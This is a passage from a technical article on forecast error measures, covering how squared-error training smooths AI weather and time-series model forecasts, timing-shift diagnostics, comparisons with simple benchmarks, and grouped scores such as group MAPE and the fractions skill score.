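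Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and use a measure for which that quantity is the best forecast. If they ask only for "a forecast" and choose the measure afterwards, a forecaster can score poorly for reporting a different quantity from the one the measure favors.

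### What training on squared error does to a model

Developers of machine-learning models choose an error measure, called the loss function, in advance and adjust the model's parameters to minimize it on past data. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast means, so when the timing of a peak is uncertain, it produces the low hump from the earlier example.

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* contains a short derivation of how much flatter the forecasts become. Take actuals with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast with the same average, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the actuals. The expected squared error is

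$$s^2+1-2s\rho,$$

which is smallest at $s=\rho$. The best size for the forecast's swings, relative to the real ones, is thus equal to its correlation with them. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 should have swings half as large as the real ones, and one that has no correlation should be flat.

Substituting $s=\rho$ gives a squared error of $1-\rho^2$, while a forecast with full-sized swings ($s=1$) has $2(1-\rho)$. The RMSE of the full-sized forecast is therefore higher by a factor of $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$:

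| Correlation with the actuals | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE with full-sized swings | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| RMSE with the best swings | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Cost of realism | 41% | 29% | 15% | 5% | 1% |

Once the forecaster shrinks the swings, any positive correlation is enough to beat a flat line, and the limit of 0.5 no longer applies.

Weather combines patterns of many sizes, and the small ones are harder to predict. The derivation applies to each size separately, so a model trained on squared error keeps the large patterns and weakens the small ones. Subich and colleagues observed this while training a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. The model first sharply weakened temperature patterns about 400 kilometres across, then restored some of their strength as its predictions improved. Their strength stayed close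 to the correlation throughout.

Other AI weather models smooth their forecasts as GraphCast does. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten models with very different designs and found that all those trained on squared error lost energy at small scales. The models also underestimated extreme events, and the underestimate grew the further the event was from normal.

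### A loss function that keeps the swings

To prevent the smoothing, Subich and colleagues rewrote the squared error at each scale as a sum of two parts. If $a$ is the strength of the forecast pattern and $b$ that of the real one, then

$$\text{squared error}=(a-b)^2+2ab(1-\rho).$$

The $(a-b)^2$ term penalizes errors in strength, and the other term penalizes poor correlation. Because the correlation penalty is multiplied by $a$, a model can reduce it by weakening its patterns. The new loss function replaces $ab$ with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$. Weakening the forecast below the real strength then no longer reduces the correlation penalty, and the loss is lowest when the forecast has the real strength, whatever the correlation.

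The team continued training the published GraphCast model with this loss for about 26 days of computing time on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of this size from scratch. They report that the effective resolution of its five-day forecasts, the size of the smallest patterns it represents realistically, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. The two figures come from different criteria. The original model loses a quarter of the energy in patterns of 1,250 kilometres, and a larger share in smaller ones. The new model has no comparable loss, so its 160-kilometre limit marks where its patterns start to become too strong. The forecasts did become sharper, but the ratio of the two figures is not a precise measure of how much.

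The clearest practical benefit was for tropical cyclones. The original model made them too weak, increasingly so at longer horizons, while the new one matched the intensities in the weather data used for training. Both models predicted the storms' positions equally well, so the realistic intensities did not depend on better position forecasts.

The effect on ordinary squared error is less clear, because the study reports RMSE only for averages of nine forecasts that start 12 hours apart. The RMSE of these averages changed little overall. The original model had a lower RMSE at short horizons, and the new one did at long horizons. But averaging smooths the forecasts, which removes much of the penalty for sharpness. For single forecasts, the formula above implies a higher RMSE wherever the new loss restores the swings without improving the correlation. The increase could be up to 41 percent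 for unpredictable patterns, though these small patterns contribute little to the total error.

GraphCast was still too smooth after the same extra training with absolute error (MAE), though somewhat sharper at medium scales. The new loss worked less well for rainfall, making the combined forecasts worse at short horizons. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, so it does not split naturally into waves of different lengths. The same is true of household electricity use and spare-parts demand, so the method may not carry over to them.

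### Median forecasts of rare events

If a series is zero except during occasional events, a model that forecasts the median predicts zero whenever the probability of an event is below one half. It therefore gives the same forecast for an hour with a 1 percent chance of an event as for one with a 49 percent chance.

*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) examined this in twelve time-series foundation models, large models that can forecast a new series without further training. The data were Amazon customers' purchases, sales in two retail datasets, New York taxi pickups and Wikipedia page visits. Each forecast covered 64 hours or days, including at least one with an event and at least one without. For seven of the models, including TimesFM-3, the forecast is a median. For the other five, it is either an average of simulated futures or a single number that the model produces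 directly.

Schoess and von Wangenheim called a forecast near-flat if its highest and lowest values differed by no more than 2 percent of the average past event, and near-zero if it never exceeded 1 percent of that average. The ranges below cover all the models in each group:

| | Near-flat | Near-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecasts, Amazon data | 77–93% | 66–91% |
| Median forecasts, other data | 14–65% | 11–54% |
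| Other forecasts, Amazon data | 0–32% | 0–7% |
| Other forecasts, other data | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The forecasts with more movement were hardly better than the flatter ones at predicting when events would happen. Schoess and von Wangenheim ranked the 64 time points by forecast value and scored how near the top the events came, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. No model in either group beat a simple reference, such as the usual seasonal pattern, by more than 0.031.

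Some of the models with flat median forecasts did produce useful information about timing that the median left out, but only a little more. The seven median models also produce quantiles, values that the outcome should stay below with probabilities of 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. Ranking the time points by the average of these quantiles instead of the median gave a clear improvement in 27 of 35 comparisons, and the largest gain over the reference rose to 0.057.

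### Do pointwise losses ignore time?

*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) makes a more fundamental objection to training on pointwise errors. Such losses add up a separate error for each time point, which the paper interprets as treating the future values as independent of each other. It measures the resulting "optimization bias" by how far the true joint distribution of the values is from one in which they are independent. For a common class of linear processes, this quantity is

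$$\frac{T}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}+\text{constant},$$

where $T$ is the length of the series, $\sigma_z^2$ its variance and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ the variance of the error that remains in the best one-step forecast. The bias is therefore largest for the most predictable series. In an experiment that seems to confirm this, a neural network trained on squared error did worse on a pure wave than on the same wave with noise, relative to the best linear forecast in each case.

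This does not show that the squared error has the wrong minimum. A perfect forecast has zero error however strongly the values depend on each other, and for an uncertain series, the mean given the past still minimizes the expected squared error at each time point. The formula measures the dependence between time points, not the error that a pointwise loss causes in a forecast. If a network fails to learn a pure wave, the loss may be hard to minimize in practice, but the wave still minimizes it.

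The proposed remedy, which converts the series into waves or wavelets before computing the loss, fits that reading. It lowered one model's MSE by 5.2 percent and its MAE by 5.0 percent on average over 11 forecasting datasets. These are pointwise errors, so the new loss moved the model closer to the pointwise optimum. The objection does hold for the shape of a forecast. The hump of 28, 64 and 28 has the lowest expected squared error even though demand cannot follow that path, and no sum of separate errors can reflect this.

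### The best score for the wrong question

If the timing of the peaks is uncertain enough, a flat forecast has a smaller expected error at each hour than a spiky one, so a pointwise score isn't flawed merely because the flat forecast scores better. It may still be the wrong score, because the user may not need to know the value at each hour. MAPE is especially hard to justify on a volatile series, because it can penalize a false peak ten times as much as a missed one, and few users lose that much more from a false peak.

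The choice of measure may make little difference in many applications. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found that measures differed only slightly, on average, in how they ranked forecasting methods. But an average over many series can hide large differences on the volatile ones, and a statistical ranking does not account for what users gain or lose by acting on a forecast.

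Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, measured that gain for a battery operator trading on the German electricity market. Each day, the operator buys power in the hour with the lowest predicted price and sells it in the later hour with the highest predicted price, if the expected profit is large enough. Serafin and Weron trained simple models on squared, absolute, percentage and asymmetric errors, and on their own loss for the price difference between two hours. This loss is the absolute error plus a heavy penalty if the forecast has the wrong sign, because the operator would then buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one. On data from 2021 to 2024, it gave higher profits per trade and better risk-adjusted returns in most cases. It still compares one forecast with one outcome at a time, but that outcome is the price difference the operator's profit depends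 on.

Rostami-Tabar recommends starting any forecast with the decision, then identifying the quantity it requires, and only then choosing the error measure. In the example at the start, demand is certain to reach 100 at some point in the ten hours, yet the best hourly forecasts are flat lines at 10 or 19. If an operator needs to know how high demand will go that day, the quantity to forecast is the peak, and the best forecast of it is 100 under squared error, absolute error and MAPE.

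## What to check when the graph and the score disagree

Someone looking at a plot of the running example would probably prefer Late, even though it has the largest error on five of the six measures. Late's peak is as tall as the actual peak and only an hour away, which is a small distance on the chart, so the viewer takes the two for the same event. A pointwise error instead compares Late's peak with the ordinary demand at hour 5.

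### How people compare two curves

In *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues showed 18 volunteers a short segment of a brain recording and asked which of four other segments was most like it. Two of the four came from a search by Euclidean distance, which compares series point by point and ranks them in the same order as RMSE. The other two came from dynamic time warping (DTW), which can stretch or squeeze the time axis to line up features. On line charts, the volunteers picked the best DTW match 1.87 times as often as the best Euclidean match.

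The volunteers saw the curves in separate rows, shifted sideways, so they could not compare them point by point. Forecast plots usually overlay the curves, which makes delays easier to see, so the preference may be weaker there. The preference also depends on the type of chart, as the ratio fell to 1.23 when colour instead of height represented the values.

Visual judgements are also inconsistent. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) collected 14,586 ratings from 622 people, mostly academics, for *In Defense of Metrics*. Each rating compared two simulations of a river's flow with two years of observations. Participants could prefer either simulation or call them equally good or equally bad. In a smaller second round, where several people rated each pair, one person's answer matched another's only 43 percent of the time and matched the majority answer of the other raters 51 percent of the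 time.

A statistical model given only 14 numerical measures of the simulations predicted the ratings with 51 percent accuracy, and a neural network given the curves themselves reached 50 percent. Gauch and colleagues conclude that the measures capture whatever the raters agree on, and that hydrologists should use plots only as a "sanity check".

This is good evidence for using several measures together, but not for using MAPE, which was not among the 14. One of the 14 was the average delay between real and simulated peaks, which pointwise errors don't measure. The charts also covered two years of daily values, so few raters could have noticed a one-day delay, which would have been barely more than a pixel wide on a 1,000-pixel chart.

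An earlier survey, which Gauch and colleagues built on, compared the visual choices of 150 hydrologists with each of 60 measures. Few measures matched the experts' choices in more than 60 percent of cases. For high flows, the closest match was a measure that sorts the observed and simulated flows by size before comparing them, and so ignores timing. For low flows, it was the median absolute percentage error. But the experts saw the low flows on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, which encouraged them to think in relative terms. The leading measures were also too close together for their exact order to mean much.

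A missed peak and a false peak of the same height look equally bad on either kind of axis, but MAPE scores Late's false peak as ten times worse than the missed one.

### When a copy looks like a forecast

A plot can also make a worthless forecast look good. If Late were only a persistence forecast updated every hour, its plot would look the same.

The illusion is strongest on a random walk. Over 500 steps, it typically covers a range of about 36 times the standard deviation of one step. A forecast that copies the previous value therefore has an average error of about 2 percent of the chart's height, and its delay is 0.2 percent of the width. The two curves look almost identical, although the copy contains no information about whether the next step will be up or down. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers notice the short horizontal distance between the curves, but the forecast error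 is the vertical distance. They complain that many papers offer plots of a few arbitrarily chosen series as "proof" that a method works, without comparing it with a simple benchmark.

*Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows a forecast of Goldman Sachs shares that looks nearly perfect until you zoom in on a few days and see that it lags the actual price. *Improving LSTM Neural Networks for Better Short-Term Wind Power Predictions* (2019) describes a neural network trained on wind power that had learned to repeat the last value. Line plots over long periods hid this, but a step plot, which holds each value constant until the next one, showed the forecast trailing the actual values by one step.

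The wind-power paper treats this lag as a failure of training. The lagging forecast may have been close to the right answer, though, since Hewamalage and colleagues count wind power among the series that behave much like random walks. On such series even good methods trail the actuals, and they often improve on persistence by only a few percent. A visible lag therefore doesn't prove that the model is bad, but it does mean that the resemblance between the curves can't be taken as evidence of skill.

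Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of actuals against forecasts, which removes the time axis. This works well for spiky series. Late's two errors would lie far from the diagonal, at opposite corners. On a long random walk, however, the points for a persistence forecast still lie close to the diagonal, because neighbouring values differ little compared with the series' full range. Plotting the changes helps more. A persistence forecast always predicts a change of zero, so its points fall on a straight line at zero however much the actual changes vary. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* recommends forecasting returns instead of prices for a similar reason.

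A plot can also make a good forecast look bad. For a random walk, the best forecast from a single starting point is a flat line, which looks like the output of a broken model.

The following five checks distinguish these cases and require little more than a spreadsheet. It makes sense to do them in order because the early ones can expose faults that would distort the later ones.

### Step 1: list the largest percentage errors

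One check is to sort the time points by percentage error and list the five largest errors with their actual values. If most of those values are small, MAPE is inflated because it divides by them.

Late's false peak, where the actual value is 10, accounts for 91 percent of its total percentage error. Mean's five largest errors also occur where the actual value is 10, while Low's only error is at the real peak.

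The next step is to recompute the score with MAE or WAPE and see whether the ranking changes. Here, Late still comes last under both, so MAPE's denominator doesn't fully explain its low rank.

### Step 2: shift the forecast and recompute the error

Move the whole forecast earlier or later by up to $K$ steps and compute the error each time. For a shift of $k$ steps, the MAE is

$$\text{MAE}(k)=\frac{1}{n-2K}\sum_{t=K+1}^{n-K}|y_t-f_{t+k}|,\qquad k=-K,\dots,K.$$

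A positive $k$ moves the forecast earlier. The sum leaves out $K$ steps at each end, so that every shift uses the same actuals. Otherwise a shift might look good only because it pushed a difficult hour off the edge. With $K=2$, the running example keeps hours 3 to 8:

| Shift | 2 h later | 1 h later | None | 1 h earlier | 2 h earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Low | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
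| Mean | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Shifting the Late forecast one hour earlier eliminates its error, so the error came entirely from timing. The flat forecasts have the same error at every shift because shifting a flat line doesn't change it.

On real data, the largest shift should be well below half the length of any regular cycle, or Monday's forecast may match Tuesday's actuals. One-hour-ahead and six-hour-ahead forecasts also need separate tests, because they may have different lags.

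The lowest error in the table is not a fair score for the forecast, because the tester picks the best shift after seeing the actuals. With enough shifts to choose from, even a random forecast will improve a little.

### Step 3: interpret the result

A sharp dip at one shift, repeated over many peaks, points to a constant lag. One common cause is a timestamp fault. The forecast may be in local time and the actuals in universal time, or one file may label each hour by its start and the other by its end. Another cause is a persistence forecast, which copies the last observed value. The two look the same one step ahead but differ at longer horizons. A persistence forecast made $h$ steps ahead lags by $h$ steps, so its dip moves as the horizon changes, while a timestamp fault gives the same lag at every horizon.

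If a forecast lags the series because its time stamps are wrong, correcting them and scoring it again is enough. If it lags because the model copies recent values, the lag can't be removed, because that would require values not yet known when the forecast was made. If the model is consistently late for some other reason and forecasts far enough ahead, the forecaster can shift its forecasts earlier, but should check the correction on new data.

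Late's dip comes from a single peak, so we cannot tell from this example whether the lag is constant. We can rule out copying, because we assumed that the forecast was made before hour 1.

When the error has no clear dip across the shifts, the timing errors may vary or the forecast may be mostly noise. Suppose a forecast predicts every one-hour peak at the right height, but equal numbers of peaks come two hours early, one hour early, on time, one hour late and two hours late. Each shift from −2 to +2 hours then lines up one peak in five and misplaces the other four, so at all five shifts the MAE is 1.6 times that of a forecast without peaks. Peaks at random hours also give a level curve, at close to 2 times the MAE of the forecast without peaks. Testing wider shifts can help tell the two apart, because the first forecast's error rises to 2 times at a shift of three hours, while the random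 forecast's error stays level.

Testing each day separately and listing the best shifts is usually more informative. For Haben's commuter, whose routine runs an hour late once a week, the error over all five weekdays together is lowest at a shift of zero, because the forecast is right on four of them. The daily list would be 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1, which identifies the late day. The shift is negative because the forecast was early. If the best shifts vary erratically from day to day and barely reduce the error, noise is the more likely explanation. A control forecast with no timing information shows how much improvement to expect from chance.

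### Step 4: compare the size of the swings

The simplest check for a muted forecast is to divide its standard deviation by that of the actuals. A ratio of 0.3 means the forecast's swings are less than a third of the real size. The ratio that minimizes squared error equals the forecast's correlation with the actuals, so a low ratio can be acceptable by that standard if the correlation is also low. But if the correlation is 0.8, a ratio of 0.3 is too low even by that standard.

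Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, propose three more detailed measures. With $\bar y$ for the average of the past values, they are:

$$\text{Mean Attraction Ratio}=\frac{\text{average of }|y_t-\bar y|}{\text{average of }|f_t-\bar y|}$$

$$\text{Path Volatility Ratio}=\frac{\text{average of }|y_t-y_{t-1}|}{\text{average of }|f_t-f_{t-1}|}$$

$$\text{Mean Bias Ratio}=\text{share of time points where }y_t-\bar y\text{ and }y_t-f_t\text{ have the same sign}$$

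The first two measures should be near 1. Higher values indicate a muted forecast and lower values an overactive one. The Mean Bias Ratio is the share of time points at which the forecast misses on the side of the past average. It should be about 0.5 for a noisy series, and values above 0.7 suggest that the forecasts stay too close to the past average. A perfect forecast scores 0 because it has no misses.

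If the past average in the running example is 19, the results are:

| | Late | Low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Attraction Ratio | 1 | 1.8 | infinite |
| Path Volatility Ratio | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Mean Bias Ratio | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

(The published formulas add a tiny constant to the denominators, which turns "infinite" into a very large number.)

Late passes the first two tests because neither depends on when the swings occur. Low's Mean Attraction Ratio is only moderately high, even though Low never moves, because the measure counts any distance from the past average as movement. A flat forecast of 35.2 would get a perfect 1. The Path Volatility Ratio doesn't count distance from the average as movement, so it is the safer of the two for spotting a flat forecast.

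Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested three foundation models, Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai, on artificial series simple enough to forecast almost perfectly. On trends and regular cycles, the average Path Volatility Ratios were 1.90, 1.88 and 2.20, and the average Mean Bias Ratios were 0.69, 0.66 and 0.80, so the forecasts were too smooth and too close to the past average. Uncertainty hardly justifies muted forecasts of such predictable series, though it can justify them for a real household's demand.

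### Step 5: score the simple forecasts

The final check is to compare the forecast with a persistence forecast and a flat forecast at the past average, all scored on the same time points. Dividing the forecast's MAE by the MAE of each simple forecast gives two ratios, and a ratio below 1 means that the forecast did better than that simple one. The persistence forecast must use the same information as the forecast it is compared with. If the forecast was issued at the start of a ten-hour period, persistence must repeat the last value known at that point for all ten hours.

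In the running example, the last value before hour 1 was 10, so a persistence forecast issued then is identical to Low. The flat forecast at the past average is identical to Mean:

| | Late | Low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE relative to persistence | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| MAE relative to the past average | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1 |

Late scores worse than both simple forecasts. But the apparent winner, Low, is itself a simple forecast, and its MAPE of 9 percent required no knowledge of the coming peak. Reporting only the 9 percent would make Low look impressive. Late would have a ratio of exactly 1 against a persistence forecast updated with a new reading every hour, but that comparison would be unfair because Late does not get those readings.

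*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) applies this step to the S&P 500. It points out that a neural network's RMSE, in index points, cannot show whether the network has learned anything unless it is compared with the RMSE of a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous day's close. The benchmark therefore flags every model that fails to beat persistence.

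The comparison can reveal faults that a plot would hide. In one test, Ghoroghchian and colleagues asked Chronos-2 to forecast 48 steps of a random walk and gave it a second series that ran 48 steps ahead of the first, so it already contained the values to be forecast. The model's MAE relative to persistence was 1.02 without the second series and 0.98 with it. A model that used the information properly would have scored close to zero. In a similar test with NVIDIA's share price, the advance information cut the MASE of a small linear model trained on the data by 62 percent. It cut the MASE of Chronos-2, which had no such training, by 6 percent.

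### When the scores are equal

Models with nearly the same score can produce very different graphs. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets, including electricity demand, cash withdrawals and exchange rates. They kept every model whose MASE on validation data was within 5 percent of the best. On some datasets, hundreds of models met that threshold.

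On 80 percent of the steps, at least one of these models predicted a rise while another predicted a fall. At a typical starting point, the most divergent pair disagreed about direction on 84 percent of steps, though this is the highest of three rates, calculated separately for the forecasts, their revisions and their errors. The earliest and latest forecast peaks were on average 57 percent of the horizon apart.

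These figures describe the extremes of a large group, and the extremes tend to move further apart as the group grows. On a typical step, only 20 percent of the models went against the majority. Some of the largest disagreements also come from exchange rates and Bitcoin prices, which behave much like random walks, so the direction of their next step is hard to predict.

The electricity results are harder to dismiss. In one forecast for Queensland, 165 of 332 models put peak demand on one evening and the other 167 put it on the following morning. The average gap between two models' forecasts was also only weakly related to the difference in their timing, with average rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.27.

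Albini and colleagues measure differences in timing by finding the shift at which two forecasts correlate best, much as in step 2. But they compare the models with each other rather than with the actuals, so they can tell that the models disagree but not which is right. In Queensland, about half of the models must have had the wrong time for the peak, and a grid operator would not have been able to tell which half from their overall scores.

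## Averaging errors over groups of time points

If a forecast's error comes mostly from timing, one remedy is to compare totals over several hours instead of single hours. A peak that is forecast an hour late then usually falls into the same total as the real one, so the two errors of the double penalty cancel out. Some users care mainly about the total anyway. Rostami-Tabar, Goltsos and Wang (2023) explain in *Forecasting for lead-time period by temporal aggregation* that a company replenishing its stock needs a forecast of total demand until the next delivery arrives.

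### Add first, then drop the signs

To compute a group error, choose a group length $k$, cut the series into groups of $k$ consecutive time points, and add up the actuals and the forecasts in each group. The error of group $G$ is the difference between the two totals, which equals the sum of its signed errors:

$$E_G=\sum_{t\in G}y_t-\sum_{t\in G}f_t=\sum_{t\in G}e_t$$

Only then take absolute values. With $m$ groups, the grouped versions of MAPE and WAPE are

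$$\text{group MAPE}=\frac{100}{m}\sum_{G}\frac{|E_G|}{\left|\sum_{t\in G}y_t\right|},\qquad \text{group WAPE}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_G|E_G|}{\sum_G\left|\sum_{t\in G}y_t\right|}.$$

Using averages instead of totals gives the same percentages, because $k$ cancels.

Errors can cancel within a group only if they are averaged before their signs are dropped. Averaging the absolute errors within equally long groups, and then averaging the groups, gives the same result as averaging all the absolute errors at once. For example, Late's absolute percentage errors average 198 percent over the first five hours and 0 over the last five, which gives 99 percent, the same as its hourly MAPE. A "weekly MAPE" calculated by averaging daily absolute percentage errors therefore contains the full double penalty.

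*Error measures* illustrates the difference with errors of 2 and −2, which add up to 4 if the signs are dropped before adding and to 0 if they are dropped afterwards. It also shows that grouping can reverse a ranking, using monthly demand that alternates between 10 and 12. Month by month, a flat forecast of 11 is off by 1, so it does worse than a forecast that follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low. In groups of two months, however, the flat forecast has no error, while the zigzag forecast is always 1 unit too low.

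Grouping also reduces the problem of zeros. In the intermittent series of *Foundation or Formula?*, about 70 percent of the actuals are zero, but only 1.4 percent of groups of twelve time points would contain no orders.

### Where the boundaries fall

In groups of five hours, the actual totals of the running example are 140 and 50. Late has the same totals and scores 0 percent. With groups of two, its score depends on where the first group starts:

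| MAPE | Late | Low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hours | 99% | 9% | 89.1% |
| Groups of five, from hour 1 | 0% | 32.1% | 61.1% |
| Groups of two, from hour 1 | 106.4% | 16.4% | 85.1% |
| Groups of two, from hour 2 | 0% | 20.5% | 83.9% |

(The last row leaves out hours 1 and 10, which have no partner.)

If the first group starts at hour 1, the boundary between hours 4 and 5 separates the real peak from the forecast one. Late then does even worse than without grouping. The false peak still adds 90 percentage points to the score, because its error halves from 900 to 450 percent but is averaged over five groups instead of ten hours. The missed peak adds 16.4 points instead of 9.

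How often this happens is easy to work out. Let a one-hour peak be forecast $d$ hours away from the real one. Between the two lie $d$ places where a boundary could fall. Boundaries come every $k$ hours, so each of these places has a boundary for exactly one of the $k$ possible starting points, and for $d\le k$ no two of them share the same one. The share of starting points that separate the peaks is therefore

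$$\frac{d}{k}\qquad(d\le k).$$

When the forecast peak and the actual peak are one hour apart, they fall in different groups half the time with two-hour groups, a fifth of the time with five-hour groups and 4 percent of the time with 24-hour groups. If the delay is longer than the group, the peaks always fall in different groups.

Late can thus score either 0 or 106 percent depending on the starting point, and an analyst who tries several could pick the more convenient one. Computing the score for all $k$ starting points and averaging the results prevents this. On a long series, this is practically the same as moving a window of $k$ hours along one step at a time, which Rostami-Tabar and colleagues call overlapping aggregation. Ten years of monthly data contain 40 separate quarters but 118 overlapping three-month windows. These windows share most of their data, so they do not provide three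 times as much evidence. The first and last few hours also fall into fewer windows than the rest, which matters in a series as short as ten hours.

Fixed boundaries are still right if the user also works with fixed periods. For example, a supplier who pays for the difference between forecast and actual use in each calendar day needs a score that groups time points by calendar day.

To avoid the problem at the edges, the next table assumes that the ten hours of the example repeat over and over. The scores are averages over all starting points:

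| Group length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, MAPE | 99% | 53.2% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Low, MAPE | 9% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 27.7% | 32.1% | 47.4% |
| Mean, MAPE | 89.1% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Late, WAPE | 94.7% | 47.4% | 31.6% | 23.7% | 18.9% | 0% |
| Low, WAPE | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Mean, WAPE | 85.3% | 75.8% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 47.4% | 0% |

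Under WAPE, Late ties with Low when groups contain two time points and beats it when they are longer. Low misses the peak wherever the groups start. Late makes two errors of that size, but by the boundary result it makes them at only a share $d/k$ of the starting points, so its total error is $2d/k$ times Low's. Late therefore beats Low whenever the group length $k$ is more than twice the timing error $d$.

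MAPE again demands more. For a peak of $r$ times the base level, a split produces a missed-peak error of $(r-1)/(k+r-1)$ and a false-peak error of $(r-1)/k$, while Low has the first of these every time. Late therefore wins if

$$d\,(2k+r-1)<k^2.$$

With $r=10$ and a delay of one hour, the shortest group that satisfies this condition is five hours long. The denominator problem shrinks as the groups get longer, because the quiet hours around a peak make the totals more alike.

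### What a group conceals

Adding up the hours in a group discards their order. In groups of five starting at hour 1, a forecast with its peak at hour 1 scores 0 percent, just like Late, although its peak is three hours early and Late's is one hour late. The difference matters to a battery operator who charges until the forecast peak and then discharges. At the actual peak in hour 4, the battery would already be empty with the early forecast and still charging with Late.

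Grouping the hours also hides the height of the peak. A forecast of 28 in each of the first five hours and 10 in each of the others has totals of 140 and 50, so its error is also 0 percent, even though its highest value is just over a quarter of the real peak.

Errors from different events can also cancel. In the table above, Late scores 0 percent with groups of ten, wherever the groups start. A group that starts at hour 5 contains one day's forecast peak and the next day's real peak, nine hours later, and the errors at those two peaks cancel.

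Comparing the largest value in each group instead of the total can recover the height. In groups of five, Late has the right maxima, 100 and 10, while the forecast of 28 is 72 percent too low in the first group. Owens (2018), in *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics*, warns that the same maximum can come from a single spike, several peaks or a value that stays high throughout. The maximum also depends on the resolution of the data, since averaging quarter-hourly values into hourly ones lowers a short spike much more than a broad peak.

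### Why grouped scores are usually lower

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so the grouped WAPE of any forecast, good or bad, cannot exceed its hourly WAPE if the actuals are all positive and both cover the same hours. If the hourly errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error of a $k$-hour total grows with $\sqrt{k}$ while the total itself grows with $k$, so the percentage error falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. A forecast with a typical hourly error of 50 percent would have a daily error of about 10 percent, even though the forecast itself had not improved.

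Errors can cancel within a group only if some are positive and others negative. The forecast Low never exceeds the actual values, so its WAPE stays at 47.4 percent for every group length. Its MAPE rises from 9 to 32.1 percent in groups of five, because half of the groups now contain the peak it misses.

A grouped score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of simple forecasts that were grouped in the same way and had the same information. Late's 0 percent in groups of ten is unimpressive because Mean, a flat line, also has 0 percent. It is fair to compare Late's 24.4 percent in groups of five with Low's 32.1 percent in groups of five, but not with Low's hourly 9 percent.

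A model scored on totals doesn't have to forecast totals directly. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues compared two methods on series from the M4 forecasting competition: forecasting the original series and then adding up the forecasts, and adding up the data first and then forecasting the totals. Adding up the data first didn't make the forecasts more accurate overall, whether or not the groups of time points overlapped.

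### Counting the hours above a threshold

Some users care less about totals than about how often a series is high. Meteorologists use a grouped score for this, the fractions skill score. Roberts and Lean introduced it in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (2008) to test whether detailed weather models predicted rain any better.

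They first chose a threshold, such as 4 millimetres of rain, and marked every grid square where the rain exceeded it, once for the radar observations and once for the forecast. Around each square they then drew a larger square and computed the fraction of marked squares inside it. The score compares the two sets of fractions. For a time series, with $o_j$ for the fraction of hours above the threshold in the actuals of window $j$ and $p_j$ for the same fraction in the forecast, it is

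$$\text{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum_j(o_j-p_j)^2}{\sum_j(o_j^2+p_j^2)}.$$

The denominator is the largest error these fractions could produce, which occurs when forecast and actual events never fall in the same window. The score therefore ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

For one isolated peak, the boundary result reappears. A window of $k$ hours contains the real peak in $k$ positions and the forecast peak in another $k$, and the fraction is $1/k$ each time. In $2d$ positions the window contains only one of them, so

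$$\text{FSS}=1-\frac{2d/k^2}{2k/k^2}=1-\frac{d}{k}.$$

Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, quote the same formula for narrow bands of rain. The score is 0 until the window is longer than the displacement, and reaches one half when it is twice as long. Roberts and Lean regarded a score of about one half as the mark of a useful forecast. (Their exact threshold is ½ plus half the share of squares with rain.)

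Their test covered ten days with showers and thunderstorms in the summers of 2003 and 2004. The model with a grid spacing of 1 kilometre reached the useful level in windows of about 40 to 70 kilometres, which were 10 to 20 kilometres smaller than the 12-kilometre model needed. Forecasters had already seen this advantage in detailed models, but pointwise scores had not shown it. At scales below about 10 to 15 kilometres, the detailed model was not the best.

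Antonio and Aitchison object to the threshold of one half. Its derivation uses one forecast in the numerator and a different one in the denominator, and does not account for window size. In one of their examples, a rainfall forecast for East Africa reached the threshold in windows about 2,000 kilometres wide, even though at that scale it tended to put the rain where little was observed. They recommend comparing the score with that of a random forecast, a long-run average or persistence in windows of the same size.

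The running example shows how much difference this makes. Let the threshold be 50 and let the ten hours repeat. The random forecast in the second row predicts a peak in each hour with a probability of 10 percent, and the last row replaces the denominator with the error of a forecast that never predicts a peak:

| Window length | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Random forecast | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
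| Late, relative to no peaks | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

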